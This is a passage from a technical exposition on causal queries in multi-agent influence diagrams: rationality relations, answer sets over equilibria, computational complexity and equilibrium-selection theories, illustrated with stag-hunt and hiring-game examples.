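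The near-best-response relation loosens the best-response relation by allowing every rule whose expected payoff is within ε of the highest. Hammond and colleagues offer it as a way to model agents who settle for a good enough choice because finding the best one takes effort. In the stag hunt with h = 3 and ε = 0.1, if both hunters use the same rule, they can hunt stag with any probability from 0 to about 0.035 or from about 0.715 to 1. The chance that they hunt a stag together is then either at most about 0.1% or between about 51% and 100%. This tolerance, a thirtieth of the value of a hare, barely changes the outcomes near the hare equilibrium but puts the mixed and stag equilibria in one long interval.

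### Which mechanisms matter to which decision

A rationality relation may list inputs that make no difference. A mechanism variable is relevant to a decision rule, under a given set of relations, if changing that variable alone can change the set of acceptable rules. The minimal mechanised graph keeps arrows into a decision rule only from the variables relevant to it.

For best response, the agent's expected payoff shows where relevance can come from. It is a sum over the situations in which the agent may have to decide, and each term multiplies three things:

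- the probability that the situation arises,
- the probability of each action there, which is the decision rule itself,
- the expected payoff from that action in that situation.

Because the agent controls the second factor, another mechanism can matter only by altering the first or the third. Hammond and colleagues turn this into a test on the graph, which checks for an open path from the mechanism either to the agent's observations or, with those observations and the agent's action held fixed, to the payoffs its decision affects. If there is no such path, the mechanism is irrelevant for all parameter values. If there is one, the mechanism is relevant for some parameter values, though it may make no difference in the game at hand.

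Under subgame perfection only the third factor counts, because the agent has to choose well in every situation, including those that never arise. In the hiring example, if every applicant is hard-working, a lazy applicant's plan has no effect on anything, so best response allows any plan for that case. If half the applicants are lazy, best response allows only the best plan. The share of hard-working applicants is therefore relevant to the applicant's rule under best response but not under subgame perfection. It is relevant to the firm's rule under both, since the firm uses it to infer what a degree means.

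Relevance limits how far an intervention can reach. If no chain of arrows leads from the changed mechanism to a decision rule, the conditions on that rule stay the same. Suppose the warehouse owner raises the first robot's reward for a quick order from 5 to 7, and both robots satisfy the subgame perfect relation. A quick move that meets a patrol is now worth 2.5 to the first robot, so it switches from moving slowly to moving quickly. The second robot, which used to stay put, now patrols, but its decision rule is still to patrol only after quick moves. An analyst who knew that rule before the change could therefore still use it afterward. Under plain best response, this assumption would be unsafe. Before the change, a plan to patrol after quick moves with any probability from 0.8 to 1 was enough to keep the first robot slow, because a quick move was then worth no more than 2 to it. Once quick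 moves happen, the second robot's only best response is to patrol after them with probability 1, so its rule might have to change.

In the stag hunt, the arrows allow a change in one hunter's payoffs to affect the other's behaviour. Suppose a dealer offers Hunter 1 a price of 5 per hare, while Hunter 2 still gets 3. Hunter 1 will hunt hare whatever Hunter 2 does, so Hunter 2's best response is to hunt hare too. If the pair had been hunting stag, Hunter 2 changes its behaviour even though its own payoffs are the same. The effect passes from Θ1 to Π1 and then to Π2.

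### No best-response relation removes a strict equilibrium

Subgame perfection and trembling-hand perfection both make the best-response relation stricter, and each removes some equilibria. But making the relation stricter still leaves more than one equilibrium in the stag hunt, as it does in any game with more than one strict equilibrium.

Suppose that every relation in a game is serial and allows only best responses. Then every strict equilibrium of the game is a rational outcome.

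In a strict equilibrium, an agent would lose by any change to its own strategy, including a change to the rule at a single decision. So when all other decision rules are held at their equilibrium values, the equilibrium rule at that decision is the only best response. The relation there allows only best responses and, because it is serial, must allow at least one rule, so it allows the equilibrium rule. The same holds at every decision, so the equilibrium satisfies all the relations at once and is therefore a rational outcome.

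In the stag hunt with h between 0 and 4, both hunting stag and both hunting hare are strict equilibria, and no relation of this kind can remove either of them. A stricter relation can remove the mixed equilibrium. If each hunter hunts stag whenever the two choices are equally good, then a hunter whose partner hunts stag with probability h/4 must hunt stag for certain, so the mixed pair is no longer an equilibrium. But when the price of hares falls from 3 to 1, the effect on joint stag hunting still ranges from −1 to +1, because the two strict equilibria alone produce that range.

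The proof also shows that refinements can exclude only equilibria that are not strict. The robots' unnecessary patrol and the baker's spoiled flour both belong to situations that never arose, where every plan was equally good, so neither profile was strict. But some equilibria that are not strict survive refinement. When half of all applicants are hard-working, the hiring game has equilibria in which nobody goes to university, the firm hires everyone without a degree, and it hires graduates with any probability from 0 to 1. None of these is strict. The firm does best to hire a graduate if at least a third of graduates are hard-working, and since there are no graduates, small mistakes by applicants can produce any proportion of hard-working graduates. Trembling-hand perfection therefore keeps all of these equilibria. So does subgame perfection, because the firm's decision and the applicant's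 depend on each other and neither is a subgame on its own.

The proof depends on how one agent would respond if the others used certain rules. A rationality relation describes this response. In the stag hunt, the relation gives a clear answer at both strict equilibria, and the two answers do not conflict. If the hunters disagree, it is about which rules the others are using, which is an input to the relation.

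### Relations that capture any set of outcomes

Hammond and colleagues also write that rationality relations can "capture arbitrary sets of policy profiles as rational outcomes". This is true of any nonempty set, as a short construction proves, though it sounds like a contradiction because the set might include the stag equilibrium but not the hare equilibrium.

Any nonempty set of profiles can be the exact set of outcomes under some choice of serial rationality relations. One profile in the set serves as a reserve. At each decision, if some rule would complete the other decisions' rules to a profile in the set, the relation allows exactly the rules that do so. Otherwise, it allows only the rule from the reserve profile. The relation is serial because it always allows at least one rule, and every profile in the set satisfies all the relations. Conversely, suppose a profile satisfies all the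 relations. If at even one decision the others' rules can be completed to a profile in the set, the relation there ensures that this profile is in the set. Otherwise, every decision uses its reserve rule, so the profile is the reserve, which is also in the set.

The construction does not use payoffs, so the limit does not apply to it. Some of its relations have to allow choices that are not best responses. For the stag hunt with "both hunt stag" as the only desired outcome, it gives each hunter the relation "hunt stag, whatever the other does". These two relations have one joint solution, which is an equilibrium, so the prediction looks sensible in the undisturbed game.

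The trouble starts with an intervention. Let h = 3, and suppose that the landlord orders Hunter 2 to hunt only hares and that Hunter 1 knows this before choosing. The relation for Hunter 2 is replaced by the order. Hunter 1's relation stays as it was, and Hunter 1 goes after the stag alone:

| | Hunter 1's choice after the order | Hunter 1's payoff | Loss compared with 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-response relation | hare | 3 | 1 |
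| "Hunt stag, whatever the other does" | stag | 0 | 4 |

A landlord who had to compensate Hunter 1 for the order would owe 1 on the first account and 4 on the second. If the hunters do respond to each other, the second figure is wrong, and the analyst introduced the error to get the right equilibrium before the order.

We can shrink the error but not remove it. Suppose that only Hunter 1 hunts stag unconditionally, while Hunter 2 plays best responses. Both hunting stag is still the only outcome. We now correctly predict what Hunter 2 does when Hunter 1 is given an order, but our prediction for Hunter 1 when Hunter 2 is given an order is as bad as before. Alternatively, suppose both hunters always play best responses, except that Hunter 1 hunts stag when Hunter 2 is certain to hunt hare. This exception removes the hare equilibrium, but it also implies that Hunter 1 would hunt hare if Hunter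 2 hunted hare on 99% of days, and stag if Hunter 2 hunted hare every day.

Some exception of this sort is unavoidable. If both hunting hare is not a rational outcome, then for at least one hunter the relation does not allow "always hunt hare" as a response to a partner who is certain to hunt hare. Because the relation is serial, it must allow some other response, and every other response carries some chance of hunting stag alone. Allowing near-best responses does not solve the problem. With h = 3 and ε = 0.1, a hunter facing such a partner must still hunt hare with probability at least 29/30, even if the relation excludes the exact equilibrium.

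The unconditional relation can still be correct. Hunters bound by an oath might go after the stag alone, and then the loss of 4 is the correct prediction. Records of undisturbed hunting cannot show which relation is correct, because oath-bound hunters and ordinary hunters in the stag equilibrium behave identically until someone interferes with one of them. The choice of relation has to rest on evidence about how people respond to each other. An analyst who believes that the hunters best-respond, and also expects them to hunt stag, holds two separate beliefs. The second needs a selection function, which applies to the game as a whole.

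## Answers as sets: every equilibrium, some equilibrium, and bounds

An analyst who trusts a set of rationality relations but has no view about which equilibrium people will play can still report everything the relations allow. Hammond and colleagues define the answer to a causal query this way, as an answer set containing every value the query takes across the rational outcomes. For a prediction, the analyst computes the quantity of interest in each rational outcome that gives the observed event positive probability. For an intervention, the analyst changes the game and computes the quantity in each rational outcome of the changed game. If the agents learn of the intervention too late to adapt, the rational outcomes are those of the original game.

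### From a set to a claim

Hammond and colleagues treat a query as a logical formula that leaves the policy profile unspecified. "The worker's expected payoff is above 3" is neither true nor false until the agents' decision rules are given. One can complete the formula with a quantifier, claiming that it holds in every rational outcome or in some. One can also report the largest and smallest values of a quantity such as the payoff across those outcomes, as analysts do with credal networks, which are Bayesian networks that allow a set of possible values for a probability instead of one number.

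In the stag hunt with h = 3, the probability that both hunters hunt stag has the answer set {0, 9/16, 1}. So in some outcome both always hunt stag, and in every outcome the probability differs from 1/4. The bounds alone, 0 and 1, do not rule out 1/4.

One equilibrium in which a rule leads to disaster is enough to warn that it could, but promising that it won't requires considering every equilibrium.

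### A signalling game with three kinds of equilibrium

The hiring example illustrates these definitions. The firm sees a worker's education but not the worker's temperament. Half of workers are hard-working and half are lazy. A worker gets 5 from being hired and loses 1 by going to university if hard-working, or 2 if lazy. The firm gets 3 for hiring a hard-working worker, −2 for hiring a lazy one, −1 for rejecting a hard-working one and 0 for rejecting a lazy one.

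The firm hires attendees with probability q and non-attendees with probability s. A hard-working worker expects 5q − 1 from attending and 5s from staying away, so prefers to attend if q exceeds s by more than 1/5. A lazy worker prefers to attend if q exceeds s by more than 2/5. If the firm believes that a worker is hard-working with probability m, it expects 3m − 2(1 − m) from hiring and −m from rejecting, so it prefers to hire when m is above 1/3.

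Hammond and colleagues list three families of Nash equilibria:

| | Who attends | Firm hires those who attend | Firm hires those who stay away | Worker's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody attends | no one | with any probability q from 0 to 1 | always | 5 |
| Some attend | half of the hard-working | always | with probability 4/5 | 4 |
| Everybody attends | everyone | always | with any probability s from 0 to 3/5 | 7/2 |

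If nobody attends university, the firm learns nothing when a worker doesn't attend, so m is 1/2 and the firm hires. The worker is therefore certain to get the job without attending, and university isn't worth its cost, however the firm would treat a worker who attended.

If some workers attend, an attender must be hard-working and gets the job. Those who stay away are hard-working workers, who make up a quarter of all workers, and lazy workers, who make up half. So m is exactly 1/3, and the firm is willing to hire those who stay away with probability 4/5. That probability makes hard-working workers indifferent about attending.

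If everyone attends, the firm learns nothing from attendance and hires them all. A lazy worker gets 3 and would stay away only if that gave a higher payoff, which requires s above 3/5.

None of the remaining combinations is an equilibrium. For example, university attendance cannot perfectly separate the two types, because the firm would then hire exactly those who attend, and a lazy worker would attend to get 3 instead of 0.

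### Seeing a worker attend and sending a worker

Suppose we learn that a worker attended and ask for the worker's expected payoff. The equilibria in which nobody attends drop out, because the observation has zero probability in them. If only some attend, the attender is hard-working and gets 5 − 1 = 4. If everybody attends, the expected payoff is 7/2. The answer set is therefore {7/2, 4}.

Now suppose someone forces the worker to attend university, whatever the worker's type, without the firm knowing. This rules out no equilibrium, because an intervention is not evidence about which equilibrium people were playing. The worker is hard-working half the time, so university costs 3/2 on average, and the expected payoff is 5q − 3/2. In equilibria where some or all workers attend, q is 1 and the payoff is 7/2. In equilibria where nobody attends, q can be anything from 0 to 1, so the payoff can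 be anything from −3/2 to 7/2.

Hammond and colleagues, however, give the answer as {−3/2, 7/2}, a set with just two members, although their own list of equilibria allows every q. They print the same two numbers in the journal version, and Fox repeats them in a thesis a year later. The numbers are correct as bounds, but the set leaves out every value between them, which would mislead someone who tested the model. If a firm hires attenders half the time, workers sent to university in secret average 1. That result is consistent with an equilibrium, but it would refute the model if the printed set were correct.

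If the firm knows about the intervention, the uncertainty disappears. In the lottery of Hammond and colleagues, which sends each worker to university with probability 1/2, the firm hires everyone, so the worker expects 5 − 3/4 = 17/4. The other answers in this table follow from the same list of equilibria:

| Query about the worker's expected payoff | Answer set |
|---|---|
| No observation and no intervention | {7/2, 4, 5} |
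| We observe that the worker attended | {7/2, 4} |
| Someone forces the worker to attend and the firm does not know | every value from −3/2 to 7/2 |
| Someone forces the worker to attend and the firm knows | {7/2} |
| A lottery decides and the firm does not know | every value from 7/4 to 17/4 |
| A lottery decides and the firm knows | {17/4} |

The probability of getting the job shows the difference between seeing and doing most clearly. Given that a worker attended, the firm hires with probability 1 in every equilibrium consistent with that observation. If someone secretly sends the worker, the probability can be anything from 0 to 1. In the greenhouse, observation and intervention differed because the weather affected both the lamp and the seedling. Here the firm applies the same rule to an attender either way, and the answers differ only because the observation rules out equilibria that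 the intervention does not.

Observing a decision rule also differs from imposing one. No equilibrium contains a worker who flips a coin regardless of type, so conditioning on observing that rule gives an empty answer set. If we impose the rule by lottery and the firm knows this, the answer is 17/4.

### Identical records, different answers

In two towns, nobody goes to university and the firm hires every worker. The firm would hire a graduate in the first town but reject any graduate in the second. Both towns are in equilibrium, and their records of education, hiring and profit are identical, however long they are kept. If a charity secretly sends a random worker to university, the worker's expected payoff is 7/2 in the first town and −3/2 in the second.

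The same thing happens when everybody attends. The firm would hire a worker without a degree with some probability s between 0 and 3/5, but no such worker ever applies. If someone secretly keeps a worker at home, the worker's expected payoff is 5s, which is between 0 and 3.

Neither subgame perfection nor trembling-hand perfection removes any of the equilibria in which nobody attends. In the trembling-hand case, Hammond and colleagues allow the minimum probability of a mistake to depend on what the agent has observed, so hard-working and lazy workers can err at different rates. Suppose that hard-working workers attend by mistake with a small probability ε and lazy ones with probability 2ε. One attender in three is then hard-working, which makes the firm indifferent about hiring. Any q is a best response, and workers still prefer to stay away. As ε shrinks to zero, these equilibria approach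 the original one with the chosen q. The whole interval from −3/2 to 7/2 therefore survives.

The result depends heavily on that ratio. If both types err equally often, half of the attenders are hard-working, the firm hires them, and forced attendance is worth 7/2 in every remaining equilibrium. The same follows if mistakes that lower payoffs more are much rarer, because attending by mistake lowers a lazy worker's payoff by 1 more than a hard-working worker's. For the firm to refuse graduates, lazy workers have to err at least twice as often. At any fixed ratio other than two to one, the firm either always hires a worker who attends by mistake or never does, which yields only the two values that Hammond and colleagues report. An analyst who finds the bottom of the interval implausible can therefore remove it only by adding an assumption about mistakes that the refinement does not include.

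### Queries with the same answer in every equilibrium

A query is equilibrium-invariant if it has the same answer in every rational outcome. The analyst can then report one number without deciding which equilibrium people play. Examples are the payoffs under a lottery and under compulsory attendance, when the firm knows which is in place. A query can be invariant even if the game has several equilibria. Under compulsory attendance, for example, equilibria can differ in how the firm would treat workers who stay away, but no worker does, so the payoff is the same.

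Invariance is a property of a query, so one game can have both invariant and non-invariant queries. In two-agent zero-sum games, where one agent's gain is the other's loss, each agent's expected payoff is invariant even if the agents' behaviour is not. Suppose that one equilibrium gave agent A more than another did. In the worse equilibrium, A could switch to its strategy from the better one, which guarantees A at least the better payoff because B's reply in the better equilibrium is already the worst one for A. A would therefore gain by switching, so the worse combination could not have been an equilibrium. If an announced change turns one zero-sum game into another, its effect on each agent's expected payoff is therefore a single number, however many equilibria the two games have.

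A claim can hold in every equilibrium even when the quantity it describes varies. For example, secretly forcing attendance never raises the worker's payoff, but the loss depends on the equilibrium. The payoff doesn't change if everybody attends anyway, falls by 1/2 if some attend, and falls by between 3/2 and 13/2 if nobody attends.

In any Nash equilibrium, secretly replacing an agent's decision rule with another that the agent could have chosen cannot raise its expected payoff, because otherwise the agent would have had a reason to make the change itself. The argument fails if the other agents know of the replacement, since they may then respond. For example, in the equilibrium where everybody attends, replacing the worker's rule with an announced lottery raises the worker's expected payoff from 7/2 to 17/4.

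### Why an effect can be less certain than the levels behind it

An effect is a difference between two levels, so its uncertainty combines the uncertainty in both. Suppose that a quantity lies between 0.6 and 0.7 before a known intervention and between 0.65 and 0.75 after it. If any equilibrium before can precede any equilibrium after, the effect can be as low as 0.65 − 0.7 = −0.05 or as high as 0.75 − 0.6 = 0.15, so its sign is unknown. In general, the width of the range for the effect is the sum of the widths for the two levels, here 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The fall in the price of hares is the extreme case, since its effect can be anything from −1 to +1.

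The announced lottery shows that the effect of a change can be undetermined even when the payoff after it is determined. The worker's payoff afterwards is exactly 17/4. Before, it was 5, 4 or 7/2, depending on the equilibrium, so the effect is −3/4, +1/4 or +3/4.

If the agents do not know of the intervention, the same decision rules apply before and after, so the analyst should subtract within each equilibrium. Suppose that someone secretly keeps the worker at home. The payoff stays at 5 if nobody attends and at 4 if some attend. If everybody attends, it falls from 7/2 to between 0 and 3. The effect within an equilibrium therefore lies between −7/2 and 0. Subtracting the extremes of the two sets of payoffs instead gives a range from −5 to +3/2, which wrongly allows for a gain because it compares payoffs from different equilibria.

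The home-insurance study of Hammond and colleagues has both kinds of query. Before a ban on charging existing customers more than new ones, the share of customers who change insurer is 0%, 28.8%, 43.2% or 72%, depending on which savvy customers switch when they are indifferent. After the ban it is 0% or 43.2%. The effect could therefore be anything from a fall of 72 points to a rise of 43.2 points. Hammond and colleagues weight the outcomes on each side equally, obtain a fall of 14.4 points, and count this as confirming the regulator's hypothesis that switching would decline. That conclusion depends on the weights. By contrast, they find that the customer's expected payoff is the same in every outcome on each side, at £52 before and £23.12 after. (The prices that they state give £23.20.)

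The study is better evidence about the arithmetic than about insurance, because its outcomes with switching fail a check of whether a firm could earn more at another price. Before the ban, a firm that loses its savvy customers at a price of £244 earns £38 on each of the 28% who remain, or £10.64 per original customer. Firms in the example can set any whole-pound price, and at £243 the firm would keep all its customers and earn £37 on each.

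### What it costs to compute an answer

We could list the equilibria of the signalling game by hand. A general method for two agents is to guess which actions each agent uses with positive probability, then check whether some probabilities make all of those actions best responses. Each check is easy because the conditions are linear, but the number of possible guesses grows quickly. There are 9 with two actions per agent, more than a million with ten, and about 1.1 trillion with twenty.

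Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel (1989), in *Nash and Correlated Equilibria*, showed that a fundamentally faster method is unlikely. They proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-agent game has a Nash equilibrium in which each agent gets at least a given payoff. No known algorithm solves NP-hard problems in time polynomial in the size of the input, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. A "some equilibrium" query can therefore be hard even when the game is a plain table. An "every equilibrium" query is equally hard, since answering it means checking whether a counterexample exists. Gilboa and Zemel also showed that it is hard to decide whether a game has only one equilibrium, so an analyst cannot count on a quick test to rule out multiple equilibria.

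Finding any one equilibrium is a different task, because Nash's theorem guarantees that one exists. Fox notes that it is still PPAD-hard in the worst case. PPAD is a class of certain search problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a fast algorithm.

Influence diagrams add to the computational difficulty, because they can describe very large games in little space. Fox proves that checking whether a given policy profile is a Nash equilibrium is coNP^PP-complete. To refute a profile, one must find a better policy for some agent among exponentially many, and evaluating a candidate requires calculating probabilities in a Bayesian network, which can itself be hard. If the graph is close to a tree, these probabilities are easy to calculate and the problem becomes coNP-complete, which is still hard but less so. If agents may forget what they did or knew, even deciding whether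 an equilibrium in separate decision rules exists is NEXPTIME-hard. "Some equilibrium" queries are at least as hard in general, because asking whether some equilibrium has a property that every profile has is the same as asking whether an equilibrium exists.

Fox also identifies a tractable case. If the decisions can be solved one after another, each depends on few observations, and best responses are easy to compute, an algorithm can find an equilibrium in pure strategies in polynomial time. That one equilibrium can prove a "some" claim or disprove an "every" claim, but finding a property in it does not show that every equilibrium has that property.

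Fox gives an algorithm for interventions that are visible to only some of the agents. It draws a rational outcome at random, fixes the rules of the agents who will see no further changes, applies the next interventions, and repeats. Each run therefore returns one member of the answer set. For the secretly forced worker, one run might give −1 and the next 3. The average over many runs depends on how the draw weights the equilibria, and those weights are a prior over them.

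Computer scientists have studied the same two kinds of question under the name rational verification, which concerns systems whose programs pursue their own goals. E-Nash is the problem of deciding whether a property holds in some Nash equilibrium of the system, and A-Nash is the problem of deciding whether it holds in all of them. The properties can describe behaviour over unlimited time, such as "every request eventually gets a reply". For goals of this kind, Julian Gutierrez, Paul Harrenstein and Michael Wooldridge (2015) showed in *Iterated Boolean Games* that both problems are complete for doubly exponential time, so in the worst case the running time grows like an exponential of an exponential of the size of the description. Small models, and models with a helpful structure, can still be practical to check.

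### Are such answers too wide to use?

The obvious objection to answer sets is that they are often uninformative. For the price of hares, the range from −1 to +1 contains every value that a difference between two probabilities can take. The best-response relation also adds no information about the secretly forced worker's payoff. If we dropped the assumption that the firm is rational and let it treat attenders in any way at all, the payoff would still be 5q − 3/2, with q between 0 and 1, so the range would be the same.

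But it adds a great deal about others. If we allow any hiring rule, a worker under an announced lottery could get anything from −3/4 to 17/4. If we assume the firm responds optimally, the only possible value is 17/4. Comparing the answer set with the range over all decision rules is a simple way to see how much a rationality relation narrows the answer to a particular query.

A wide range of possible values can also be enough to settle a decision. Suppose a government is going to make university compulsory and must choose whether to tell the firm. The worker expects 7/2 if it does and between −3/2 and 7/2 if it does not. Announcing the policy is at least as good for the worker in every equilibrium, so the government does not need to know which one the town is in. The same holds for the lottery, which is worth 17/4 if announced and at most 17/4 if not.

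Evidence can narrow the set too. Learning that even one worker in the town has chosen to attend rules out the equilibria in which nobody attends. In all the others the firm hires graduates, so the payoff from secretly sending the next worker is exactly 7/2. In the stag hunt, evidence about play before the price fell can determine the sign of the effect but not its size.

The defence of wide answers is therefore partly right. If the relations and the evidence leave a range open, a single number hides an assumption, and the reader cannot tell whether the number came from the data or from the analyst's choice of equilibrium. The defence is less convincing when the range is wide because of equilibria that nobody expects. An answer set gives a town that refuses graduates the same standing as one that hires them, although refusal requires lazy workers to enter university by mistake at least twice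 as often as hard-working ones. It also includes the mixed equilibrium of the stag hunt, in which people hunt hares more often when hares are worth less. An analyst who thinks some equilibria are much more likely than others cannot express this in an answer set, and can use it only by ranking or weighting the equilibria.

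## Equilibrium selection functions and priors over equilibria

A selection function assigns to each game one of its equilibria, or a probability distribution over them. Combined with a set of rationality relations, it gives a single answer instead of an answer set. Because it applies to the game as a whole, an analyst can use it to express the expectation that two hunters will hunt stag without misdescribing how each responds to the other. Suppose we use the best-response relation at h = 3 and a function that selects "both hunt stag" wherever that is an equilibrium. If the landlord orders Hunter 2 to hunt only hares, Hunter 1's best response is to hunt hare too. This is the altered game's only equilibrium, so the function selects it.

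### What a causal question requires of a selection function

A causal question compares two games, so the selection function has to cover both. A description of present behaviour is not enough. For example, "These hunters go after hares, as their parents did" identifies an equilibrium at h = 3 but does not determine whether they would still hunt hares if h fell to 1.

Payoffs alone may not be enough to select an equilibrium. In the battle of the sexes, swapping the two people and the two venues turns the ballet equilibrium into the football equilibrium but leaves the payoff table unchanged. A function that depends only on the payoffs therefore can't favor either one. If it must return a single equilibrium, it has to return the mixed one, in which the couple miss each other five times out of nine and have an expected payoff of 2/3 each. Real couples do better by using facts that are not in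 the table, such as whose birthday it is.

The selection function must also stay the same when the intervention happens, although the equilibrium it selects may change. Suppose the mayor announces the lower price of hares in a speech urging everyone to hunt stag. If the hunters then switch to stag, an analyst who assumes a fixed selection function will attribute the switch to the price, even though the speech may have caused it.

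Canen and Song's (2020) *A Decomposition Approach to Counterfactual Analysis in Game-Theoretic Models* formalizes this requirement for econometric work. If a policy leaves the set of equilibrium actions at given payoffs unchanged, it must also leave the probability of each action at those payoffs unchanged.

Suppose there are 100 valleys with a pair of hunters in each. In 60 valleys a hare is worth h = 3, and 6 of the pairs there hunt stag together. In the other 40 a hare is worth h = 1, and 28 of the pairs do. If the value of a hare falls to 1 everywhere, the condition implies that pairs in the 60 valleys will hunt stag at the same rate as pairs in the other 40, so the share of all pairs hunting stag will rise from 34% to 70%. The analyst can predict this without working out the equilibria or how hunters choose among them. It is enough that all hunters see the new value and that the unobserved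 differences between valleys are unrelated to the value of a hare.

If the price in the 60 valleys fell to 1/2 instead, a value that no valley has had, the records would not show how those pairs would play. Canen and Song's method then gives bounds. Between 0 and 60 of those pairs would hunt stag, so the total, including the 28 elsewhere, would be between 28 and 88. The method does not apply to policies that add or remove players or actions, because no existing market shows how people play the new game.

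Several rules that economists commonly use meet the condition, such as always selecting the equilibrium that is best for all players, or the one most profitable for a particular firm. Canen and Song call the condition "not innocuous", though reasonable for small policy changes. It can fail, most obviously, when past play affects which equilibrium is selected. Hunters in a valley where hares were expensive for generations may keep hunting them after the price falls, and would then behave differently from hunters in a valley where hares were always cheap. In simulations where the selection rule changes after the policy, Canen and Song find that their predictions get worse as the change gets larger.

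### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

The simplest rule is payoff dominance, which selects an equilibrium that gives every agent more than any other equilibrium does. In the stag hunt, it selects "both hunt stag" for every h between 0 and 4, since that equilibrium gives each hunter 4. Lowering h from 3 to 1 therefore doesn't change the selection. The rule selects no equilibrium in the battle of the sexes, where the two people rank the equilibria differently.

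John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten (1988), in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, paired payoff dominance with risk dominance, which compares how much an agent loses by being wrong about the other agent. In a game with two agents and two strict equilibria, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two agents' losses from deviating alone. This product is (4 − h)² for the stag equilibrium and h² for the hare equilibrium. At h = 3 the products are 1 and 9, so hare is risk dominant. At h = 1 they are 9 and 1, so stag is risk dominant. If the agents play the risk-dominant equilibrium, the fall in price therefore raises the probability of a joint stag hunt from 0 to 1.

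In a symmetric game like this one, the same test amounts to checking which choice is better against a partner who is equally likely to make either. Stag is worth 2 against such a partner, so the selected equilibrium changes at h = 2. If the hunters get different prices, h1 and h2, stag is risk dominant when (4 − h1)(4 − h2) exceeds h1 × h2, which simplifies to h1 + h2 < 4. If Hunter 2's price stays at 3, cutting Hunter 1's price can therefore change what Hunter 2 does, but only if the cut takes it below 1.

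Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority when it conflicts with risk dominance. Harsanyi later reversed this and relied on risk dominance. So with the same payoffs and rationality relations, the effect of cheaper hares is 0 under their joint theory and +1 under Harsanyi's revised theory.

Their theory also includes the tracing procedure, which shows how initial beliefs could develop into an equilibrium. It begins with a prior belief about what each agent will do and defines a game for each t from 0 to 1. In game t, an agent's payoff is (1 − t) times its payoff against the prior plus t times its payoff against what the other agent actually does. At t = 0, each agent plays a best response to the prior, and at t = 1, the game is the original one. The procedure follows the equilibrium as t increases.

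Suppose h = 3, Hunter 1 starts out 90% sure that Hunter 2 will hunt stag, and Hunter 2 gives Hunter 1 only a 50% chance of doing so. At t = 0, Hunter 1 hunts stag, with an expected payoff of 3.6, and Hunter 2 hunts hare. As t grows, Hunter 1 gives more weight to the fact that Hunter 2 is hunting hare, and the expected payoff from stag falls as 3.6 × (1 − t). It reaches 3 at t = 1/6, and Hunter 1 switches to hare. Hunter 2 would have switched to stag at t = 1/2 if Hunter 1 had kept hunting it. The procedure ends with both hunting hare.

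The outcome depends on the prior, and Harsanyi and Selten supply one for comparing two equilibria. They assume each hunter has some belief about the chance that the other hunts stag, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Hunting stag is the better choice when that chance exceeds h/4, so the prior probability that a hunter hunts stag is 1 − h/4. At h = 3 this probability is 1/4, so hunting stag has an expected payoff of 1 and the procedure selects hare. At h = 1 it is 3/4, so hunting stag has an expected payoff of 3 and the procedure selects stag. The selected equilibrium again changes at h = 2.

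### Private errors, rare mistakes and noisy choice

Risk dominance also follows from quite different accounts of what people know and how they learn. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme (1993) drop the assumption that agents know the payoffs exactly. Suppose the value of a hare could be anything, including less than 0 or more than 4, and each hunter observes it with a small private error. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume all values are equally likely beforehand and errors in either direction are equally common.

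A hunter who sees a hare value above 4 hunts hare whatever the other does. If a hunter sees a value just under 4, the other is as likely to have seen a higher value as a lower one, so there is about a 50% chance that the other saw more than 4 and is hunting hare. A stag is then worth at most about 2 and the hare almost 4, so this hunter hunts hare too. That lowers the cutoff above which everyone hunts hare, and the same reasoning keeps lowering it until it reaches 2, where a 50% chance that the other hunts stag makes a stag and a hare equally good. Hunters who see a value below 0 hunt stag whatever the other does, and the same argument raises the cutoff below which everyone hunts stag to 2. Each hunter therefore hunts stag after seeing less than 2 and hare after seeing more. As the errors shrink, the outcome approaches the risk-dominant equilibrium.

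This account depends on what the hunters know about each other's information, and an intervention can change that. If a crier reads out the price, each hunter knows that the other heard the same number. A hunter who hears 3.9 then has no reason to think that the other may have heard more than 4, so the chain of reasoning never starts, and both strict equilibria are available again. Global games therefore handle publicly announced price changes least well.

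Another group of theories replaces reasoning with learning and occasional mistakes. H. Peyton Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, and Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, ask which equilibrium a population plays most of the time when mistakes are very rare. Such an equilibrium is called stochastically stable.

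In a simple version, ten hunters are paired at random each day. Each plays a best response to what the others did the day before, but has a 1% chance of hunting the other animal by mistake. At h = 3, hunting stag is worthwhile only if at least seven of the other nine did so the day before. Moving the group from hare to stag takes eight mistakes on the same day, because those who hunted stag by mistake will do so again only if they saw seven others hunt it. Moving the group back takes only three mistakes, which is far more likely, so in the long run the group nearly always hunts hare. At h = 1 the numbers are reversed, and the group nearly always hunts stag.

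These long-run shares put the effect at almost +1, but they leave out the waiting time. When the price falls from 3 to 1, a group that has been hunting hares continues to do so until three hunters make a mistake on the same day. This has a chance of about 1 in 8,800 a day, so the wait averages 24 years. With 100 hunters, the switch takes 25 simultaneous mistakes, which has a chance of roughly 1 in 10²⁷ a day, so the effect is effectively 0 within any period that a policymaker cares about.

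The selection also depends on mistakes being equally likely in every situation. James Bergin and Barton Lipman (1996) showed in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* that if the mistake rate can vary with the situation, suitable rates can make any strict equilibrium the stable one. Trembling-hand perfection had the same weakness in the hiring game, where the firm's treatment of graduates depended on the ratio of mistakes by lazy and hard-working workers.

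Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Normal Form Games*, let agents choose noisily all the time, with costly errors less likely than cheap ones. In the logit version, each hunter hunts stag with a probability p that satisfies

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(4p − h))),

where 4p − h is the advantage of stag over hare and λ is how strongly choice responds to payoff. At λ = 0 the hunters toss coins. As λ grows they approach best responses.

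| λ | Both hunt stag at h = 3 | Both hunt stag at h = 1 | Effect of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.52 | +0.44 |
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.885 | +0.88 |
| 2 | 0.00001 | 0.995 | +0.99 |

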